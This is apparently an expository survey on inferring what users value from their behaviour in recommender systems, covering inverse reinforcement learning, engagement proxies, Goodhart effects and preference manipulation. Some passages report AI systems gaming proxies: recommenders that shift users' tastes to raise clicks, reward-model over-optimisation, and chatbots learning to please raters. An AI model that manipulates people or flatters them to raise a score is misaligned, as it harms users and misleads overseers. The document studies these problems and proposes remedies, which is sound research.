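Users choose the clip far more often, yet with γ = 0.9 the article has the higher inferred reward. Few people leave after the clip, so the model treats whatever follows it as valuable and attributes the clip's popularity to that. With γ = 0.5, the future counts for less and the clip has the higher reward. The logs are the same in both cases, so the team has to choose γ. The model also treats staying as a sign of value, so it would infer the same rewards if people stayed because they were hooked.

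### The clickbait problem

The effect of impulse is easier to see in a single choice with no consequences for later ones. A user who has to pick either a clickbait clip or an article picks the clip 73% of the time. Under the exponential rule, the gap in value is

ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ +1,

in favour of the clip. Now suppose the clip is actually worth one unit less to the user than the article, but its headline exerts an impulsive pull of two units. The choice depends on the total, −1 + 2 = +1, and the user again picks the clip 73% of the time. A true gap of −3 with a pull of 4 would produce the same behaviour.

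More clicks let the team estimate the sum of value and impulse more precisely, but the team still can't tell how much of that sum comes from each. With 100 choices, the 95% margin of error on the sum is about 0.44, and with a million it is about 0.004.

The app could separate what users value from the pull of the headline by asking them in the evening what they would like to read the next day. If the pull works only when the headline is on the screen, the share choosing the clip falls to 27%, which reveals the true gap of −1. But if planning ahead removes only half of the pull, users will split evenly, and the team will wrongly conclude that they value both options equally.

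### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even without impulses, behaviour doesn't determine the reward. Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a | s), the formula for the reward becomes

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The logs give π, but V can be any function, and each choice of V gives a different reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. In the homepage example, the assumption that leaving is always worth zero narrowed these to one reward function. If leaving is worth more at bedtime than at lunchtime, the rewards are different.

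*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this ambiguity is harmless under the standard choice models as long as the environment stays the same, because the same policies are best under all the remaining candidates. If the transition probabilities change, a good result is no longer guaranteed. Product teams face this problem when they introduce a new ranking algorithm, because the recommender largely determines the transitions in the user's environment.

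Suppose that tapping "next" brings up a cookery video or a gossip video with equal probability. The team infers from how often a user taps that a tap is worth 1 to them on average. Cookery could be worth 3 and gossip −1, or the reverse. Both cases give the same average and the same tapping, but if the team switches to showing only gossip, the user gets −1 per video in the first case and 3 in the second.

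Varying the environment can resolve this. If the team raises the share of cookery to 70%, the average value of a tap rises to 1.8 in the first case and falls to 0.2 in the second, and the user's tapping changes accordingly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, more generally, data from environments whose transition probabilities differ enough can guarantee that a learned reward transfers, even if it is not fully identified. Large platforms constantly run A/B tests, which give them many varied environments. But the user has to notice the new mix, because the model assumes that people know what a tap is likely to bring.

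### Separating values from irrationality

Varied environments are not enough to infer what users value if the team doesn't know how rational those users are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

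Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who opens TikTok every evening could be any of the following:

- a person who wants nothing and opens the app mechanically
- a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what they do, including every pause and mistaken tap
- a perfectly *anti*-rational person who hates all of it and always picks the worst option.

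None of these explanations is believable, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific remedy, preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three explanations needs only that shortest program plus a line or two of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

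A realistic account of a person is probably longer. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about length with examples and present it as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

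Preferring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the opposite and reliably acts against those wants. The second description is longer by only two minus signs. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that his are better. The two motives imply exactly opposite rewards in that hand but lead to the same action.

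The result shows that assumptions about rationality have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, so a team can't justify them by how well its model predicts clicks. It doesn't show that IRL can't work, because it applies to an observer who assumes nothing about rationality, and real IRL systems always assume something.

### When the choice model is wrong

Inferring what people value from what they do requires an assumption about how the two are related. No simple assumption is exactly true of people, so the size of the resulting error matters. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in this assumption the standard models are robust to.

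Some mistakes in modelling users are harmless. If users are noisier than the team assumes, the inferred rewards are all too small by the same factor, but their order is correct. Skalse and Abate also consider a close variant of the maximum-entropy rule, in which people value each option as if they would choose perfectly afterwards. Whatever the exact choice probabilities, that model still identifies the best actions if users in every state choose the best option more often than any other. The clickbait user doesn't meet this condition, because they pick the worse option 73% of the time.

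Other mistakes can be serious even when tiny. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error reaches half of the maximum possible for some reward functions. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. In the homepage example, the article has the higher reward if γ is above about 0.62, and the clip does if γ is lower. There may also be no correct γ, because psychologists have found that people don't discount at a constant rate but give extra weight to whatever is immediate.

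These worst-case results show that a small mistake can ruin the inference, not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in action frequencies can lead to a badly wrong reward, but they note that the proof relies on users being nearly indifferent between everything, which is unlikely. A team can therefore reasonably use IRL if it checks the inferred reward against something other than behaviour.

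### What modest assumptions and a few labels can restore

People infer what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what people want.

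One approach is to build a known bias into the choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for people who give too much weight to the immediate future, inferring the bias and the preferences together. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors. Researchers have also tried to learn the choice model from data instead of specifying it, but a 2019 study of a two-step version ran into significant practical difficulties.

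Explicit labels are the most direct remedy for a product team. In the clickbait example, suppose the team asks 400 users the next day which of the two items they are glad they chose or wish they had chosen, and 27% name the clip. The true gap is then about −1, with a margin of error of about 0.22. The gap estimated from the logs, which combines value and impulse, is +1, so the pull must be about 2. If clips with similar headlines have a similar pull, the team can use this one survey to correct millions of clicks by subtracting 2 from the apparent value of each clip.

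The correction depends on four assumptions. Respondents have to be typical of all users, their answers have to reflect what they value, and those answers have to be about as noisy as their clicks, because otherwise the two gaps are on different scales. The pull also has to be the same for clips that nobody was asked about. The team can test the last assumption by holding back some answers and checking whether the corrected values predict them.

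### A model of users with two selves

A team can also include impulse in its model of users from the start. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may hope that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has two selves. *System 2* plans ahead, and *system 1* acts on impulse. A session is a sequence of items, and four quantities describe it:

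- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.
- c is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

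A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − c from each. After that, the user would like to leave but can't do so until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user c. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c·p/(1 − p).

System 2 decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open it, and session length drops to zero.

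Moreishness has a plus sign in the first formula and a minus sign in the second. Setting v = 2 and c = 1 shows the effect of this difference.

| | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| The most moreish content users will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
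| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In an A/B test of the original content against the content in either of the next two rows, sessions lengthen from five items to eight. Users gain three units in one case and lose three in the other, but the team can't tell which from session length. If the team keeps increasing moreishness, engagement keeps rising until users suddenly quit. This could explain why some of an app's heaviest users delete it.

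Content that hooks people is often also more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. With q = 0.8 and c = 1, utility peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions average 6.2 items. Session length peaks at 14.5 items, where utility is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility until p reaches 0.55, and misleading after that.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions differs from the content with the highest utility, there are only two possible explanations. The content with the longest sessions may be more moreish, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer but be worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the highest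 utility available.

Under their model, it would also help to ask people how many items they want to watch. If they say five and the logs show that they watch eight, the three unwanted items imply p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. Removing every unwanted item isn't the right goal, however. In the example where v rises with p, users are best off with about 1.2 unwanted items per session, because the content is better than it would be with none.

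The team could also ask people how they feel after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. If p is greater than q, then beyond a certain length, longer sessions are worse for users. A prompt to take a break gives system 2 a chance to intervene, so if many people leave when they see one, they were probably hooked. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the extra time is probably unwanted.

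Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they don't fit it to platform data. It leaves out habits that build up over time. It also treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. The assumption is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who planned to work, watched comedy for an hour and was glad they did.

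### Reading utility from return visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users return whenever they expect positive utility, so a return visit doesn't show how much utility the last session gave them. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to get more information from the timing of visits. They propose that impulsive use brings people back soon or not at all, while useful content keeps bringing them back for a long time.

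They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁·exp(−β₁(t − tᵢ)) + α₂β₂·exp(−β₂(t − tᵢ)) ],

where the sum runs over all past visits and tᵢ is the time of visit i. The baseline μ is the rate at which the user would turn up anyway. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive effect of a past visit and the second is the effect of its utility. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the extra visits that each effect directly triggers, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the effects fade. The model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂, so that the impulsive effect fades faster.

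Both α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. The team describes each session by a list of features x, and the user has two lists of tastes, u₁ for impulse and u₂ for utility. A close match between x and u₁ makes α₁ large, and likewise for u₂ and α₂. Once the team has estimated u₂, it can ignore u₁ and rank items by how well they match u₂.

For example, suppose the impulsive effect fades at a rate of 4 per day, halving about every four hours, and the lasting effect fades at 0.1 per day, halving about every week. A gossip session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.05, and a session of repair tutorials has α₁ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.4. Both directly trigger 0.45 extra visits on average. After the gossip session, 0.40 of these come within a day. After the tutorials, only 0.09 come within a day and the other 0.36 come later. We can therefore distinguish the sessions by when the extra visits happen, but not by how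 many there are on average.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works in general if their model is correct. When the two effects fade at different speeds, only one set of parameters produces a given pattern of visits, and the maximum-likelihood estimates converge on it as data accumulate. The proof also requires sessions varied enough to reveal the user's response to every feature, some interval during which the content stays fixed, and content that doesn't depend on when the user's earlier visits happened. Real recommenders break this last condition whenever they react to how recently or how often someone has visited.

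The researchers tested the method on data simulated from the same model. It recovered the parameters, and its recommendations achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommendations based on impulse and utility together achieved almost half as much when the user's two sets of tastes conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not tell the two sets of tastes apart.

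It also needs a lot of data. To study the effect of different fading speeds, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users. A large platform could do this, but its team would need to know in advance which users have similar tastes.

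The theorem identifies a fast effect and a slow one. Calling the slow effect "utility" requires a separate assumption, that people keep returning to what is good for them. Simulated data can't test this assumption because it is built into the simulation. The assumption could fail in at least three ways.

People may return for a long time to something that doesn't benefit them. Fear of missing out kept many of the students studied by Bursztyn and colleagues on TikTok and Instagram. That fear can last for weeks, so the model would count its effect as utility. Agarwal and colleagues state that they leave out long-term addiction.

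Content can also benefit people without bringing them back. A tutorial on fixing a dripping tap may be very useful, but once the tap is fixed, the viewer has no reason to look for another. The model would give the tutorial a low α₂ and rank it below a series that keeps viewers coming back but never shows them how to do the repair.

The third problem is confounding. The baseline μ is constant, but during a school holiday students visit more often for several weeks, whatever they watched on the first day. The model can fit these extra visits only as an effect of earlier sessions, so it attributes the effect of free time to the content. Agarwal and colleagues list seasonal changes among the limitations of their method.

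They also accept that people may keep returning to an app that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They respond that other studies have found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so return visits should reflect utility more often than clicks do. That is plausible on average, but a ranking algorithm picks the items with the highest scores, and these could include the items for which the correlation fails. The video app's team could check by estimating α₂ for sessions that users have also rated in a survey. If the sessions with the highest α₂ don't get better ratings than those with the longest watch time, return visits are no better a proxy than watch time.

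## Theory and simulation: what optimisation does to a proxy and to its users

A high score can reflect a real benefit to the user or an error in the proxy. A ranking algorithm that searches harder for high scores finds more of both. This is one reason for *Goodhart's law*, which people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A proxy that predicts long-term satisfaction well can still fail when a system optimises for it, through *selection* or *influence*. In selection, users stay as they are, and the system picks options whose proxy scores overstate their value. In influence, the system raises the score by changing the users. The evidence on both comes from mathematical models and simulated users, so it doesn't show how often either happens on real platforms.

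### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose the video app's team has 1,000 candidate rankings. Each has a true effect V on satisfaction, but the team sees only a proxy, U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then predicts the true effect quite well, with a correlation of about 0.71.

The team launches the ranking with the highest proxy score. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the winner scores about 4.6. The expected true effect for a given score u is

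E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

which is half the score here because the two variances are equal. The winner's true effect is therefore only about 2.3.

The true effect is half of what the proxy indicated, but the team has still made the best choice available, since no other candidate has a higher expected effect. Searching more candidates also helps, and the one with the highest proxy score out of a million would have a true effect of about 3.4.

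### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this reassuring result depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Watch time could have errors like this, because a phone left playing overnight adds eight hours to the log.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with the chance of an error above x falling in proportion to 1/x³. The average true effect is then about 0.3 among rankings with a proxy score above 10, and about 0.1 among those above 30. With normal errors, these averages are about 5 and 15. In the heavy-tailed case, the average true effect shrinks as the team demands higher scores, because a huge score almost always comes from one huge error added to an ordinary ranking. With normal errors, a huge score nearly always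 includes a large true effect, because a single error of 30 is much rarer than an error of 15 combined with a true effect of 15.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for errors that are independent of the target and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required proxy score rises, the expected target value of the candidates that meet it falls back to the average over all candidates, so selection gains nothing. If the errors instead have light enough tails and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without limit.

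Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two *reward models*, which are trained models whose predictions serve as the reward for optimising another system, in this case a chatbot. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normally distributed. That suggests light-tailed errors, though searching all possible texts is infeasible. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that optimising a chatbot against small reward models eventually made its answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors were not independent of quality.

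An example adapted from theirs shows why independence matters. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad rankings, but has large normal errors for mediocre ones, whose true effects lie between −1 and 1. The errors still average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre rankings, so the winner's true effect can't rise much above 1, however many candidates the team tries.

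### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no random error can still fail if it covers only part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model requires the squares of the four to add up to no more than 100. The designers' proxy includes only engagement quality and revenue, which is easy to measure. It omits diversity, which is hard to measure, and wellbeing, which is much harder.

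| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Full optimisation | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

*Illustrative numbers for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.*

Optimisation raises total value at first, because the chronological feed has so little revenue and engagement quality that small losses elsewhere bring large gains in both. Later the losses outweigh the gains, and full optimisation leaves total value lower than at the start. Users do worse than the total suggests, because the total includes the company's revenue. Without revenue, the sum falls from 15 for the chronological feed to about 7 at full optimisation.

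Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something of value eventually pushes total value below any given level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, which diminishing returns can ensure. The second is that at least one omitted good can fall low enough. In the table, diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero, so the damage is limited. Users of real apps can also limit the damage by leaving, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when they expect no benefit from a session.

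### Engagement ignores how much people like something

In Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar's *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), maximising engagement makes users much worse off, even though they always choose what is best for them and their tastes never change. On each visit, the platform offers two items, and the user takes the better one or leaves. Leaving is worth 0 on average and popular items are worth 1, with random variation each time. Niche items are worth a lot to a small fraction of users and −1 to everyone else. If 1% of users are fans, niche items are worth 99 to them, which makes the average across all users zero.

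When both items are popular, users choose one of them on 84% of visits. Replacing one with a niche item cuts this to 76% for the 99% of users who dislike niche items and raises it to almost 100% for the 1% who are fans. Total engagement falls because fans are rare. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the fraction of fans is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows niche items. Under that policy, each fan loses almost 100 units of utility per visit, which averages to about one unit per visit across all users.

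Their alternative is to start with one item of each kind and drop the niche items for users who don't choose them. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. A platform that considers only the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement and raise utility by 29.3%.

These figures are for the limiting case in which fans are extremely rare and enjoy niche items enormously. In further calculations with other distributions of taste, engagement conflicted with utility when few users liked niche items. The size of the gain also depends on how the team measures satisfaction. A yes-or-no survey would hardly register the gain, because only about 1% of users are much better off.

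### Changing users to raise the score

A recommender that plans over many interactions can also raise its score by shifting people's tastes. Suppose the video app has plenty of celebrity gossip but few repair tutorials. Someone who comes to love gossip will click more over a year than someone who loves repairs. A system trained to maximise long-run clicks may therefore learn to turn people into gossip fans, even if nobody intends it.

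Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to detect this before launch:

1. Train a model on the logs to estimate each user's current preferences from past choices. An assumed choice rule, similar to the exponential rule in IRL, turns these preferences into a prediction of the next choice, and the training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the log.
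2. Let the new recommender show items to this simulated user. Add each simulated choice to the history, update the preferences and repeat.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations.

The same comparison can serve as a penalty in training. The recommender's reward for each item becomes the sum of the item's values under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those that random recommendations would have produced. The recommender then gets less reward for turning someone into a gossip fan, because gossip scores badly under the last two.

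The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever the recommender makes convenient. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with two that plan ahead.

| | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommendation preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
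| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

*Cumulative scores in the simulation of Carroll and colleagues (2022), with full knowledge of how users change.*

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but it changed users' preferences so that they liked things they would not have valued before. The penalty prevented most of this change but reduced engagement by 30%. The penalised system's sum is high partly because the system was trained to maximise it.

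The team also trained the recommenders on a learned model of users, as a real company would have to. The penalised system again did better, but the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36, so it greatly underestimated the harm it was meant to detect. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which planning ahead would lead to manipulation, so their results don't show how common manipulation is. Their random baseline is also debatable, since people don't naturally encounter random videos.

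### Which preferences should count?

The penalty treats preferences as safe if they develop with little influence from the recommender. But people sometimes want to change, and may be grateful, for example, to an app that introduced them to classical music. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) argues that when a system can change the preferences people use to judge it, there may be no definitive standard for what is best.

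In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 because he then believes. If doing nothing scores zero, converting him has a total score of zero after two steps and a positive one from the third. Most people would object to this outcome, but the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first exercise session and loves the rest. The numbers alone therefore don't show whether the influence is good.

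Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at that moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Rewards any change the user ends up endorsing |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
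| The user's at that moment, if preferences develop as they would without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Those of one "correct" version of the user | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
| Those of every possible version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

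A recommender that maximises clicks over time scores each step by the user's judgement at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings of finished answers is closer to using the user's final judgement, which may be one reason some chatbots learned to please people.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that requiring every possible version of a user to benefit would often mean doing nothing. Since any useful system influences people, they would rather limit the influence. Their system maximises an estimate of the user's wellbeing, subject to several constraints, including limits on how much conflict it creates between short-term wants and long-term commitments and on how much the user regrets the outcome at the end.

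This allows more than inaction, but somebody has to decide how much conflict or regret is too much. The regret test also uses the user's final preferences, so a fully converted Bob would pass it. The proposal therefore depends on its other constraints, such as a limit on how far the system may shift preferences and beliefs. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal and do not test it.

### Simulating habits

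Influence can also work through habit, without changing what a person values on reflection. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users with two decision systems. One learns from experience which actions have paid off, and the other plans ahead using a model of the consequences. The value of action a in state s is

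Q(s, a) = β · Q_plan(s, a) + (1 − β) · Q_habit(s, a),

so a user with a low β acts mostly out of habit. A short visit to social media has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long visits have unpleasant after-effects.

The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender that maximised only engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up in a pattern of overuse. Users who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform.

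The team then added a second module to the recommender and rewarded it when users stayed away and penalised it when sessions ran long. Overuse fell and more users alternated between social media and healthy activities, but over time many left entirely. Slowing the engagement module's learning and updating both modules after every interaction each made balanced use more stable. Livella and colleagues give no percentages, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also decided in advance which states were healthy, so the simulation can't show whether real users would be better off.

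Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, start from real logs instead. In the economic theory they use, past consumption makes current consumption more rewarding. They fit the equation

utility = a·C − ½·b·C² + w·C·T,

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T is a discounted total of earlier viewing in the session. A positive w means that earlier viewing increases the appeal of watching more, which they interpret as addiction. They found a positive w in two data sets, one of them with a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. In that data set, utility peaked after 6.7 minutes of viewing.

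They then trained a language model to imitate these users and showed it a more varied selection of videos that favoured less popular ones. The peak moved to about 2.3 minutes and w became negative. They interpret this as a large reduction in addiction.

But the logs contain no measure of utility, so Xu and colleagues construct one by adding the predicted probability of a click to the fraction of the video the user watched. Watch time therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and a positive w could mean only that people in the mood for videos watch more of them. The earlier peak is ambiguous for the same reason, since the simulated users may have been less hooked or may have found the less popular videos boring. Xu and colleagues also note that platforms could use the same model to keep adults watching without burning them out.

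### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for selection is to optimise less. In the example with four goods, the best result comes from stopping when the proxy reaches 10. But with independent normal errors, stopping early only reduces the gains, and the team can't tell from the proxy alone which situation it is in.

Measuring the target directly for a few candidates helps more. In the example with 1,000 rankings, suppose the team accurately measures the true effect of the ten highest scorers and launches the best one. The expected effect is about 3.0, compared with 2.3 from launching the top scorer and 3.2 if the team could measure all 1,000. Even if the errors are so heavy-tailed that the shortlist is no better than a random sample, the best of the ten has an expected effect of about 1.5.

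Engineers who train chatbots usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They maximise

E[U] − β·D,

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much the new system's choices differ from the old one's, and β (unrelated to the β in the habit model) is the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose again that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ when x is large. A system can raise its average score by at least 10 by producing outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, for which D is about 0.15. It can achieve the same with errors above a million in one case in 100,000, and D is then only about 0.0003. The true value barely changes in either case.

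Capping the proxy removes the heavy tail. The video app's team could count at most two hours of watch time per user per day, so phones playing overnight would matter little. But capping also hides real differences above the cap. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid an enormous loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for omitted goods. The system could leave everything outside the proxy unchanged. Any gain in a correctly weighted proxy would then be a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Or the designers could update the proxy regularly so that it always contains the goods that currently matter most at the margin. In the four-goods example, those are revenue and engagement quality at first. Once all four goods reach 5, they matter equally, and the designers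 should stop. Updating the proxy works if the system changes things slowly and never sacrifices one good without gaining another. It also requires fresh measurements of what people value, which a product team lacks.

Fresh labels are less useful against influence, because they come from people the system has already changed. If Bob has come to believe conspiracy theories, a new survey will record that he wants them. A team would need labels from before the change, or from a comparison group that never used the system, and would still have to decide whose judgement counts.

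Shortening the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system looks, can prevent some influence. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing from converting Bob. But a short horizon also hides delayed harm, such as the trust that clickbait erodes. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait because it gets an immediate click, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The right horizon therefore depends on whether the harm eventually lowers the score, as lost trust does, or raises it, as Bob's conversion does.

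## Offline tests: predicting satisfaction from cheap signals

Offline tests check a model's predictions against answers hidden from it. They cost far less than live experiments and expose no users to a bad ranking, but they measure only how well the model predicts what the researchers hid. In most studies of recommender systems, that is a click or a viewing time, because few data sets contain anything closer to satisfaction.

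### Fast and slow judgements

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to create a better data set. They wanted to predict what people conclude after careful thought, using mostly their first guesses. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements on two tasks:

- In the Fermi task, people judged claims such as "the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is less than 371 miles" without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it and a final 180 seconds for a slow answer.
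- In the Politifact task, people judged whether a politician's statement was true, and they could search the web. The three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

Each answer was a probability that the claim was true. The researchers hid some of the slow answers and tested how well several algorithms could predict them. They also removed most of the slow answers from the training data, to imitate a team that can collect only a few. In the most extreme version, they kept the slow answers for 3% of cases.

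| Prediction method | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Regression on all answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
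| The average response, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

*Mean squared error in predicting slow answers, from Evans and colleagues. Lower is better. The last two methods had access to the correct answers.*

With all the slow answers, the best method cut the error by 29% on Fermi and 10% on Politifact, compared with always predicting 50%. With only 3% of the slow answers, the best methods still cut it by 19% and 7%, which suggests that fast answers made up for many of the missing slow ones.

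The regression did well even though it used neither the person's identity nor the question's text. It pooled everyone's answers to the same question, so it couldn't make predictions for a question nobody had answered. The video app's team would face the same problem with a new video. The researchers also hid the person's own fast answer in about 80% of test cases, so the results mostly show how well other people's answers predict a person's slow judgement.

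Evans and colleagues concluded that their data set was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for three reasons. Fast and slow answers were too similar. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, which was too few for the algorithms to learn to recognise a hard question from its wording.

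As remedies, they suggested choosing tasks in which extra research gradually improves people's answers, collecting more answers from each person, and asking for richer answers than a single probability. They had also tried a task much closer to satisfaction, in which researchers rated how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few people volunteered.

Language models have since weakened the third obstacle, because they can now work through a Fermi estimate or check a political claim themselves. But having the correct answer isn't enough to predict people's judgments. Predicting that everyone would find the correct answer was much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. Similarly, a model that can check whether a tutorial is accurate can't necessarily predict what a particular viewer will think of it.

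Platforms have also begun to train models on survey answers, with far more data than Evans and colleagues had. But someone who answers Kuaishou's one-tap question about a video is making a fast judgement too. There is still little data on the judgements people make after days or months.

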